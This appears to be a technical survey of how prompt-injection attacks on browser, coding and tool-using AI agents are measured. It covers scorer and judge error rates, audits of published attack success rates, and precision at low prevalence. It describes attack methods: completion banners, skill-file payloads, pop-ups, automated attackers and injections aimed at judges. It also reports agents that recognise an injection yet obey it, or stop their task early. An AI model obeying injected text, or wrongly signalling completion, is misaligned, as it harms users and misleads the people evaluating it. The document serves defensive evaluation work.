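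The two flagged runs on newer models are harder to dismiss. The task was to report a bank balance. Saban's scoring program checked for $12,450, but the balance on the page changed to $8,432.67 during the experiment, so the program marked correct answers as wrong. Saban excluded the whole task, including one apparent success against each model.

However, the outdated balance affected the scoring of the user's task, not the check for a successful attack. In both runs, a banner told the agent that the task was complete. According to an appendix, each agent then finished without entering a balance, which Saban calls consistent with obeying the banner. Elsewhere, the paper states that both models read the balance correctly. If the appendix is right, the successes were genuine and the rate is 2 in 158 (1.3%), which Saban also reports.

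Saban set aside one more success against Sonnet 4.6, in which an early run of the varied-prompt test flagged a similar notice. After fixing a software bug, Saban repeated the run, saw the model resist, and attributed the first result to random variation. But one failed repeat doesn't show that the original success was false.

In all three doubtful cases on the newer models, the agent only stopped early. None would count as an exploit under the working definition given earlier, because nothing changed in an account and no private information leaked. The same applies to nearly all of the 36 successes in the single-step test. Those successes mainly show that the detector detects an agent stopping. They are weaker evidence that it would detect a leak, though Saban cites them as proof that the detector works.

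### Counting only the tasks an agent can do

GPT-4o's inability to do the tasks produced a false success, but inability can also hide a weakness, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in RedTeamCUA. Saban therefore also reports a rate that covers only runs in which the agent completed the user's task. If $A_i$ is 1 when the attack succeeds in run *i*, and $C_i$ is 1 when the agent completes the task, this rate is:

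$$\text{ASR}_{\text{able}} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

In the test of techniques from earlier papers, each model had ten runs on a leave request and ten on an email reply. Both models completed every leave request. Sonnet 4.6 completed eight of the email replies, but GPT-5.4 completed none because it ran out of steps. No attack succeeded in the 28 completed runs, out of 40 in total. Counting only completed runs reduces the sample and raises the upper bound on the attack success rate to about 12%, but it excludes runs in which the agent may not have been capable enough to carry out the attack.

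The formula has a weakness when *C* comes from the attacked runs, as it does here: an attack that succeeds by pulling the agent away from its task would be left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Measuring ability in separate runs without a payload avoids this. The weakness did not affect Saban's result, because no attack succeeded in any of the 40 runs.

### An audit of six papers

Saban also checked whether anyone could still reproduce the published rates. This report has already mentioned three of the six papers: WASP, RedTeamCUA and MUZZLE. The others are RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues, which trains a language model to write injections; TRAP, by Korgul and colleagues, which tests persuasive buttons and links; and a 2024 study by Zhang, Yu and Yang on pop-up attacks.

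| Paper | Headline rate | Target model | Could testers still use the model in April 2026? | Is the attack text public, according to Saban? | Saban's result on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98% and 26% | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o only | No, but the attacker model is | 0 of 40 |
| WASP | 58.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | 0 of 40 |
| TRAP | 25% on average | Six models | Some of them | No | 0 of 40 |
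| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% and 60% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | At least one | No | Not tested |
| MUZZLE | No single figure | Several | Some of them | No | 0 of 2 |
| Pop-ups | 86% | GPT-4o | Yes | Partly | 1 of 30 |

According to Saban, four of the six papers combine a retired model with unreleased attack text, so nobody can fully reproduce their numbers. The table doesn't clearly support that count. Only WASP has a plain "no" in both columns, and that entry is doubtful because Evtimov and colleagues describe WASP as a public benchmark with simple, human-written injections. Two other teams ran it in 2026.

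The three entries of "0 of 40" all refer to the same 40 runs, which covered ten templates. About four runs per template is too few to rule out an attack that works only some of the time.

Saban's general warning still matters to a team that inherits these numbers. If its scan of a new agent gives an attack success rate of 5% and an old paper reported 58%, the difference could come from the model, the wording of the attacks or the definition of success. WASP's 58.3% counts agents that started to follow the payload, the 86% for pop-ups counts clicks, and RedTeamCUA's 42.9% counts a case as a success if any of three runs succeeded. Saban's detector applies a stricter test, so part of the fall to zero comes from the change of definition.

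The team can separate these causes only by running the original attack text on both the old and the new model and judging the results by the same success criterion. If the old model is no longer available, the published success rate still describes that model but can't serve as a baseline for the new one.

### Why the old attacks fail

Saban's preferred explanation for the failures is the wording of the attacks. Programs such as RL-Hammer search for text that works, and the text they find often looks strange. When a person describes the same trick in plain prose, the result resembles the examples that developers have trained models to reject. If this explanation is right, the original optimised text might still succeed where Saban's approximations failed.

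To test this, Saban ran an automated attacker that added random strings of text to the templates. None of its 100 runs succeeded, but it had only five tries for each combination of task and template. It was designed to keep whichever string scored best, but every string scored zero, so the scores couldn't guide its search. Saban accepts that a stronger attacker might succeed.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from attacks on agents that call software tools instead of browsing. RL-Hammer scored 0% against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, even after training on those models. The researchers' better-trained attacker broke 93.8% of the same test cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra within ten tries. Only the injected text differed, so changing the wording alone can raise the success rate from zero to a very high level.

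However, the same experiment is also evidence that wording does not explain the decline. Text optimised by RL-Hammer, the method behind the 98% figure for GPT-4o, no longer works either. The tests differ, but the most likely reason is that developers have hardened the models. Saban cites Anthropic's own browser test, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

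Optimised wording also can't explain old success rates that came from hand-written attacks, as WASP's did. Some hand-written attacks still work. In *Prismata*, only 1 of 42 WASP attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-5.4-mini, but the agent clicked on hand-written pop-ups, adapted from the 2024 ones, in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the type. Small open models do no better. After *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* refined its pop-ups against one such model, they compromised agents running two other 2026 models in 84% to 95% of runs on average.

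Saban's study contains a similar result outside the 793 runs. VPI-Bench is a public set of attacks that appear in screenshots, with published success rates of 51% to 100% on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Saban ran its pages unchanged on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the agents began to pursue the attacker's goal in 6 of 50 runs. Five of those were among the 20 runs with malicious emails or chat messages. Most ended at a real login page that the agent couldn't pass, so they were attempts rather than completed thefts. Even so, these attacks, the only ones Saban repeated in their original form, had more effect than the approximations. RedTeamCUA gives similar evidence, since half of its 50 selected attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6.

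An attack may also fail because the agent never reads the payload. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that WASP's original attacks no longer succeed against recent models. In one task, the agent could post a standard comment on a project issue without reading the description that held the payload. The paper changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description, replaced a conspicuous title and strengthened the payloads. Attacks then succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, with a margin of 8 points. Because all of these changes were made together, their separate effects are unknown.

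Saban's test of coding agents is the clearest sign that plainly worded attacks can be effective. The payload was in a skill file, a document of instructions that a developer loads for the agent. On Sonnet 4.6, one hand-written template succeeded in all 40 runs, while two others failed in all 80. On GPT-5.4, six templates together succeeded in 227 of 340 runs, and the best succeeded in 79 of 100. A language model judged these results, and its labels matched Saban's in at least 90% of a small sample.

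Saban infers that developers have concentrated their training on browser attacks. That is plausible, but the browser and coding tests differ in more than their setting. An agent has good reason to follow a skill file, because its user installed the file for that purpose, but it has no such reason to follow instructions on a shop's page. The coding templates also came from a collection of 54, and Saban reports only a few of them. The result does show that a team can't assume a model is safe as a coding agent because no attacks succeeded against it in browser tests.

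The evidence suggests that hardening explains most of the decline in attack success, and that stricter scoring and payloads the agent never read also contribute. An attack's wording matters more for future attacks, because it determines whether a new attacker can get past the hardening.

### False zeros

An attack success rate of zero can also come from an agent that does very little. Saban also ran the techniques from earlier papers on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none succeeded in 20 runs. Saban presents this as the same pattern of resistance, but the agent completed the user's task in only one of those runs, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether a more capable agent would resist.

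*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case with the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call tools such as a banking service, to test a defence that converts untrusted text into images. No attack succeeded under the default system prompt. But when they read the runs, they found that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete, waiting for clarification that would never arrive in an automated test. The scoring program recorded each delay as a failed attack.

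Zhang and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With the new prompt and no defence, seven fixed attack templates together succeeded in 1.5% of cases, while a combined set of attacks from human experts and two automated methods succeeded in 97.6% of the banking cases. They don't report results for the combined set under the default prompt, so the jump to 97.6% doesn't measure the effect of the prompt alone. The low rate for the fixed templates suggests that stronger attacks account for much of the increase.

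The new prompt also makes the agent less cautious than its default. A request for clarification is a real defence if a user is present and turns down a suspicious payment, but it offers little protection if the agent works unattended or the user approves whatever it asks. Testers can cover both situations by running both prompts and counting delays separately from refusals.

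## How often automated scanners and judges are wrong

Recording a delay as a failed attack is one kind of error a scoring program can make. To find out how common evaluator errors are in scanners, Erez and colleagues changed only the evaluator, keeping the attacks and the models' responses the same. The labels changed substantially in 22 of the 25 attack categories they studied.

### Swapping the evaluator in Garak

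The experiment used Garak, an open-source scanner in which 82% of the built-in evaluators are rule-based. Garak sent up to 100 prompts from each category to three models (Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), and the researchers repeated every scan three times. This produced about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's default evaluator for the category then labelled each pair, as did a judge running on Grok 4.1 with a general description of a successful attack.

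The disagreement rate *D* is the share of responses that two evaluators label differently:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{E_1(x_i, y_i) \neq E_2(x_i, y_i)\}$$

Here $x_i$ is an attack, $y_i$ is the model's response, and the term in the sum is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Erez and colleagues called a category unstable if *D* was above 5%. *D* ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category, and was above 50% in six categories.

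Two evaluators can disagree often and still report the same attack success rate. If only the first evaluator labels *b* of *N* responses as successes, and only the second labels another *c*, their disagreement rate *D* is (*b* + *c*)/*N*, but their success rates differ by only |*b* − *c*|/*N*. For example, if each evaluator flags 30 of 100 responses and only 10 are flagged by both, both report a success rate of 30%, but *D* is 40%, which a team comparing only the success rates would miss.

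*D* doesn't show which evaluator is right, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier labels. Garak's defaults matched GPT-5.2's labels 72.4% of the time, and the Grok judge matched them 89.3% of the time. A majority vote among Grok and two weaker judges matched them slightly less often than Grok alone, at 88.1%, because the weaker judges could outvote Grok.

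Replacing all 22 evaluators added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. The first few replacements cost 15 cents and produced most of the gain, raising accuracy to 81.9%. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, although the researchers chose the order of replacement using the same labels they used to measure accuracy.

The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. The researchers calculated this range rather than observing it. For each category, they took the success rate that Grok reported, then added and subtracted the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way. The paper's accuracy table implies a wider range, of about 40 points, for one category.

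Changing the evaluator can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to act against its safety training. With a rule-based evaluator, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it succeeded 64% of the time on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

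### Where the errors come from

The accuracy figures for individual categories suggest several causes. This table gives a selection, with GPT-5.2's labels as the reference:

| Category | Garak's default | Grok 4.1 | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 58.9% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% | 79.3% | 66.0% |
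| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% | 85.1% | 94.0% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% | 64.3% | 75.3% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Garak's default evaluator was 2% accurate in the Misleading category, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Reversing every label would have made it 98% accurate, so it was probably testing for the wrong thing. Rules can also fail, as described earlier, by missing a refusal in unfamiliar words or by counting a reply that quotes a phrase only to reject it.

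Judges can also mistake quoted text for evidence that an attack succeeded, especially with agents, because the record of a run always contains the payload. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, therefore instructs its judge not to count an attack as successful merely because the injected text appears in an email or a tool's output.

Partial compliance causes errors in the Encoding category, which tests whether a model will decode a disguised message and repeat it. A model may decode only some of the message or get it slightly wrong, and evaluators differ on whether that counts as compliance.

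In Topic, which tests whether a model will engage with controversial subjects, no evaluator did much better than chance. A better judge probably wouldn't help, because the criterion doesn't specify how much engagement counts. Erez and colleagues suggest rewriting or removing attacks like these.

Garak's defaults beat Grok in the last four categories in the table, but only the Leak Replay result clearly favours rules over judges. The margin was 0.3 points in ANSI Escape and 2.2 in AV Spam Scanning. In TAP, GPT-4o and Phi-4 both beat the default, so the weakness was Grok's. In Leak Replay, the default did much better than all three judges. That category tests whether a model can reproduce known text, which a program can check by comparing strings. Testers of browser agents can get the same advantage by using a canary.

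### How good the reference labels are

All these accuracy figures assume that GPT-5.2's labels were right. To check this, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. GPT-5.2 had labelled 10 failed attacks as successes and missed 4 real successes.

Grok would still lead overall if 7% of the reference labels were wrong. Correcting a wrong label can turn a point for Grok into a point for the default, which narrows the gap by two. The corrections could therefore shrink the 16.9-point gap by at most 14 points.

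The results for individual categories are much less reliable. Four of the 10 false positives were in Encoding and three were in ANSI Escape. If the sample was spread evenly over the 25 categories, each had only eight responses, so the reference labels may have been wrong for about half of the Encoding responses and over a third of the ANSI Escape responses.

The check also relied on one person, who applied the same success criteria the researchers had given to Grok. It therefore shows that GPT-5.2 applies those criteria much as their author does. Someone else might interpret the criteria differently. Some of Garak's "errors" may also come from a narrower definition of success.

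*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses far more human labels (6,642) and reaches a harsher conclusion. Four widely used safety judges did only slightly better than chance on a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so every harmless reply in the set had already been misjudged at least once. This makes the test harder than an ordinary scan.

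The same paper notes that an attack with many attempts can appear to succeed only because the judge eventually mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one. One method it tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that it will flag at least one of 200 harmless replies.

Both papers scored chat replies. The Garak responses were at most 512 tokens long, and no model opened a page or took an action, so the 72% figure can't be applied to a scanner for browser agents. A tester can still use the same method by applying two evaluators to the same agent runs and reading the runs where they disagree, though both evaluators may make the same mistake.

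### Judges that read agent traces

A judge scores a browser agent by reading a trace, the record of what the agent saw and did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCHAIN*, audited a judge that reads traces, but from command-line agents whose underlying model the attacker has tampered with. People labelled 100 traces without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them on 96, and on the other four it labelled a failed attack a success.

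The 96% agreement rate overstates how reliable the judge's findings were. People confirmed only 32 of the 36 successes it reported, so one finding in nine was false. The paper cites a statistical test that found no evidence of systematic disagreement, but the test couldn't have found any with only four disagreements. Even when all four go the same way, as they did here, the *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 0.125. The judge missed none of the 32 real successes, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%.

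Other teams have published similar audits. *PISmith* (2026) checked a judge of injection attacks on text tasks such as answering questions from documents. In all four disagreements, the judge had accepted partial or ambiguous compliance as success. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests phone agents, a judge reads only the runs that a state check can't settle. The judge and a human expert disagreed mostly about whether the agent had read the payload before stopping. The judge's task in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) was easier, because it compared a web agent's results with reference answers.

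| Audit | What the judge assessed | Items | Agreement with people | Failures labelled successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erez and colleagues | Attacks on chatbots | 200 | 93% | 10 | 4 |
| *PISmith* | Injections in text tasks | 200 | 98% | 4 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues (SynChain) | Attacks on command-line agents | 100 | 96% | 4 | 0 |
| *MobileWorldSafety* | Ambiguous runs of phone agents | 76 | 92% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
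| *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* | Answers from web agents | 50 | 96% | 1 | 1 |

In the four audits that counted both kinds of error, judges wrongly reported 19 successes and missed 5. Success rates based on such judges are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. *PISmith* puts its judge's false-positive rate at no more than 2%, but it divides the judge's four errors by all 200 items. It should divide by the number of failed attacks, which gives a higher rate.

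Judges of complete web tasks do much worse. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 140 runs labelled by their own team and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The judges decided whether the agent had completed the user's task, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the 140 runs and the second for the 106.

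| Judge | Model | Failed tasks labelled successes | Successful tasks labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

With a stronger model, the two older judges counted fewer failures as successes but rejected more real successes. A red team that upgraded its judge might therefore see its attack success rate fall even though the agent was no safer.

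The researchers built the Universal Verifier themselves. It writes its scoring criteria before seeing the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so it is less likely to miss a brief but important change on the screen in a long trace. They developed it using the 140 runs, so the 8% on the outside annotators' runs is the fairer figure.

People also overlook failures in long traces. When the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs that experts had labelled successful for AgentRewardBench, an earlier test of judges, and considered 8 to be failures. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the human labels.

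AgentRewardBench covers 1,302 runs by web agents. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), it compared 12 judges and several benchmarks' own rules with experts' labels. The rules tended to miss real successes, while the judges tended to count failures as successes. Rosset and colleagues report that no judge had a precision above 70%.

Judges may report false successes partly because they treat activity as progress. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence that an agent had finished, whether or not it had changed anything. They rated runs where the agent wrongly signalled completion as more successful than runs where it openly failed. An injected agent that clicks through many pages without achieving the attacker's goal could mislead a judge in the same way.

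A state check is more reliable when its author knows the application. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a judge that reads screenshots on three benchmarks for agents that operate phones or computers, and the judge marked 15% to 28% of failed runs as successful. Programs that a model wrote to check the result were hardly better, at 17% to 26%. When the model inspected the application before writing its checks, the rate fell to 8% on the phone benchmark and 14% on a desktop one, though the system left about a fifth of the runs undecided.

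Another approach gives the judge less to decide. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a program checks which tools the agent called and with what details. When the outcome is free text, the program extracts one field, such as the body of an email, and a judge answers one yes-or-no question about it. The judge isn't given the rest of the trace, so a long series of actions can't affect its answer.

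Strict programs also make mistakes. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that the official check in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call tools, counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's entire goal. If an agent sends money to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, the check records a failed attack. The user has still lost the money, so the attack is a successful exploit under the working definition given earlier.

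### Noticing an injection and following it

Unlike a judge, an injection detector labels a page as hostile or harmless, usually before the agent sees it. The label does not indicate what the agent would do.

BrowseSafe, by Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University, tests detectors on 14,719 pages. Many pages contain harmless elements, such as hidden form fields and code comments, that resemble places where attackers hide payloads. The average accuracy of more than 20 detection models fell from 90.2% with none of these distractors to 81.2% with three. Detectors found payloads in hidden code more easily than payloads written into the visible text. No agent acts on the pages, so BrowseSafe can't produce an attack success rate.

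In October 2026 Yuetian Chen, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues published a successor, BrowseSafe++, which tests both detection and behaviour. It has 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

The collection process shows how many false alarms a detector can produce in normal use. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that matched suspicious patterns and removed duplicates. Three models then voted on the remaining pages and confirmed 58,036 as injections. Judged by that vote, about nine in ten of the classifier's flags were false, as expected when real injections are rare.

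Current frontier models also raise many false alarms when used as detectors. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall balance of errors but flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages, depending on the page's format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of clean pages but missed more attacks.

The researchers then gave 15 models a user's task on the attacked pages and compared each model's behaviour with its answer as a detector. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had flagged the page when tested as a detector. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

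This is good evidence that a model can recognise an injection and still obey it, but it doesn't show that recognition makes obedience more likely. Going by the published accuracy figures, the models flagged just under 80% of all attacked pages on average, which is about the same as the rate on pages where they followed the injection.

The criterion for "following" an injection was also loose. The tools were simulated, and a judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or a statement that the agent would comply. In another part of the study, a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been met, and the original injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks (2.1% for Sonnet 5). The two tests used different samples of tasks, but the difference in criteria probably explains much of the difference in rates.

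Success rates rose to between 31% and 95% when an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times. However, many of the goals concerned only the agent's answer, and achieving them would not count as an exploit under the working definition. Counting only goals that required a change to an account, file or message lowers the success rate from 30.7% to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and from 65.2% to 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

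A payload that gets past a detector succeeds only if the agent obeys it, has the necessary access and finishes the action before another safeguard or the user intervenes. The researchers put their own detector in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and tried the original injections on 1,024 tasks. About 56 payloads got past the detector and 14 attacks succeeded, so at most a quarter of the missed payloads led to a successful attack.

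*Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports a test by the security company Lasso in which BrowseSafe's detector labelled about 36% of Lasso's malicious prompts safe. This figure is the filter's miss rate and doesn't show how often an agent would have acted on the prompts. To measure that, a tester would have to give the same prompts to an agent and check the outcome.

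Missed detections matter more when the attacker can keep trying. With up to 64 attempts per task, the automated attacker succeeded on 84% of tasks when the Gemini agent had a detector and 94% when it did not. The detector had let the page through in 848 of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent.

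## Why rare successes produce mostly false findings

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-team scan that reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the replies, they found that most were refusals, which the scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. They argue that the main cause was the low rate of real successes. When few attacks succeed, an evaluator sees far more failures than successes, so even a moderate error rate on the failures produces more false findings than real ones.

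### Precision and prevalence

The calculation needs three quantities:

- *Prevalence* (π) is the share of attempts that really succeed.
- *Sensitivity* (η) is the share of real successes that the evaluator flags.
- *False-positive rate* (φ) is the share of failed attempts that the evaluator flags.

Out of *N* attempts, π*N* succeed and the evaluator flags ηπ*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* fail, and it flags φ(1 − π)*N* of those. Precision is the real findings divided by all findings, which is Bayes' rule:

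$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

Noumi and colleagues assume a prevalence of 5%, a little above the 3.2% that Dziemian and colleagues measured in their competition. They give a typical pattern-matching scorer a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. They then add a judge that sees only the flagged attempts, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and assume that its errors are independent of the scorer's. For 1,000 attempts:

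| | Real successes | Failed attempts | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | |
| Flagged by the scorer | 45 | 285 | 330 | 14% |
| Also flagged by the judge | 38 | 29 | 67 | 57% |

The judge removes about 256 false findings but also discards about 7 real ones. The scorer had already missed 5, so the team loses about 12 of the 50 real successes.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before any evaluation, the odds that an attempt succeeded are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies these odds by the evaluator's likelihood ratio, η/φ, which is 3 for the scorer and 8.5 for the judge. If both flag the attempt independently, the odds are multiplied by 25.5, giving 25.5 to 19, or a 57% probability of success.

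### What happens when the target improves

Now suppose the developer hardens the agent until only 0.5% of attacks succeed. That is close to the best results in Anthropic's browser tests, where the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was below 1%. At this rate, 10,000 attempts produce 50 real successes.

| Evaluation | Real successes reported | Failed attempts reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 45 | 2,985 | 1.5% |
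| Scorer, then a judge with a 10% false-positive rate | 38 | 299 | 11% |
| Scorer, then a check with a 0.1% false-positive rate | 38 | 3 | 93% |

The evaluators in the first two rows are no worse than before, but their errors matter more because there are ten times as many failures for each success. For half of its findings to be real, an evaluator with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate below 4.7% when 5% of attacks succeed, and below 0.45% when 0.5% do. As the target improves, the evaluator's false-positive rate must therefore fall roughly in proportion to the attack success rate.

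The reported attack success rate does not reveal this problem. With the scorer alone, it falls from 33.0% to 30.3%, even though the agent has become ten times harder to attack. A team reading only that rate would conclude that the hardening had barely worked.

A judge that reads whole traces probably can't achieve a false-positive rate of 0.1%, since the best judge of complete web tasks described earlier still passed 8% of failed runs. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt makes the same argument about rare software vulnerabilities and checks the evidence with ordinary code instead of a model.

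Prevalence also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded 91% of the time, and at that rate about 97% of even the crude scorer's findings would have been real. A scanner that looks accurate in a demonstration against a weak target can produce almost entirely false findings against a strong one.

### Assumed rates and measured ones

Noumi and colleagues state that their error rates are illustrative, and they publish no precision figures for their own scanner. Its second stage is still a simple scorer rather than a judge from another model family, so they haven't obtained the gain from 14% to 57% themselves. The 0.1% rate is also hypothetical.

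Their assumptions about the first stage are realistic, though. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares the scorers in PyRIT, the company's open-source scanner, with human labels. One scorer counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success. The published figures for this scorer correspond to 395 replies, 191 of them real successes. The scorer flagged 183 of the successes (a sensitivity of 96%) and 58 of the 204 failures (a false-positive rate of 28%).

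Microsoft lists this scorer's precision as 76%, but nearly half of the replies in the test set were successes. At a prevalence of 5%, the same error rates would give a precision of 15%. Another PyRIT scorer, which asks GPT-4o whether the reply achieved the attacker's objective, has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, is lower, but its precision at 5% prevalence would be 31%. PyRIT tags whichever scorer has the best F1 score, so a team that mainly wants to avoid false findings may get the worse scorer for a hardened target if it follows the tag.

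Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a scorer for agents that handle email, files and a database. The scorer recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what it did with the tool. The user's own task often required the same tool, so the scorer counted ordinary work as successful attacks. It reported an attack success rate of 21.7% over 258 runs, but the true rate was 1.2%, so 3 of its 56 findings were real.

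### When two judges make the same mistakes

The gain from a second judge depends on its errors being independent of the first evaluator's. Noumi and colleagues argue that two differently prompted models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second judge always repeats the first evaluator's verdict, it approves every flagged attempt and precision stays at 14%. If it repeats the verdict on a fifth of the flagged attempts, precision is about a third, compared with 57% when the errors are independent.

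They recommend a judge from a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the model can't fake. The evidence for changing providers is fairly weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but also that more accurate models made similar errors even when their makers and designs differed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never have been wrong.

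Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. Applied to failed attacks, it is:

$$F = \phi_1\phi_2 + r\sqrt{\phi_1(1-\phi_1)\,\phi_2(1-\phi_2)}$$

Here *F* is the share of failed attempts that both judges flag, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Using classifiers that read models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the example with 5% prevalence, if the two stages still catch 38 of the 50 real successes, these values give a precision of 34% within a family and 38% across families, compared with 57% for independent errors. Choosing a judge from another family therefore raises precision by about four points, although the correlations were measured on factual claims and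 could be quite different for attack traces.

A second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) paired language models with classifiers that return only probabilities. Where one classifier was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

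*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes an AI agent that searched a deliberately vulnerable web shop for conventional flaws. Adding a verification stage with a second model raised median precision from 35% to 47%. This multiplied the odds that a reported finding was correct by about 1.6, well short of the factor of 8.5 in the worked example. The verifier typically rejected only two findings per run. A model also assigned the labels used to calculate precision, and the planned human check is still pending.

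A judge can also fail because the material it reviews contains an instruction addressed to it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, pastes the agent's answer into its judge's prompt without separating it from the grading instructions. An injected instruction could make the judge report a false success or overlook a real one. Noumi and colleagues advise marking the content as data, but as with any prompt injection, this only makes the attack less likely to work. An error rate measured on ordinary traces doesn't cover this risk, because an attacker can choose inputs that the judge is likely to get wrong.

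### Attempts that cannot be scored

Evaluators can also miss real successes. Noumi and colleagues found that scanners often record an attempt as a failed attack when the run crashes, the provider blocks or cuts off a reply, or the judge returns something unreadable.

Let $u_1$ be the share of real successes that can't be scored and $u_0$ the share of failed attempts that can't be scored. Recording them all as failures lowers the observed sensitivity to $\eta(1-u_1)$ and the observed false-positive rate to $\phi(1-u_0)$. The likelihood ratio, Λ = η/φ, then becomes:

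$$\tilde{\Lambda} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{1-u_1}{1-u_0}$$

If real successes are harder to score than failures, the ratio falls, and so does precision. Noumi and colleagues expect this because a provider is more likely to block a reply when the attack is working. Their reasoning is plausible, but they don't measure either share. The formula also understates the problem, because it shows no change when the two shares are equal, even though the scanner still misses real successes.

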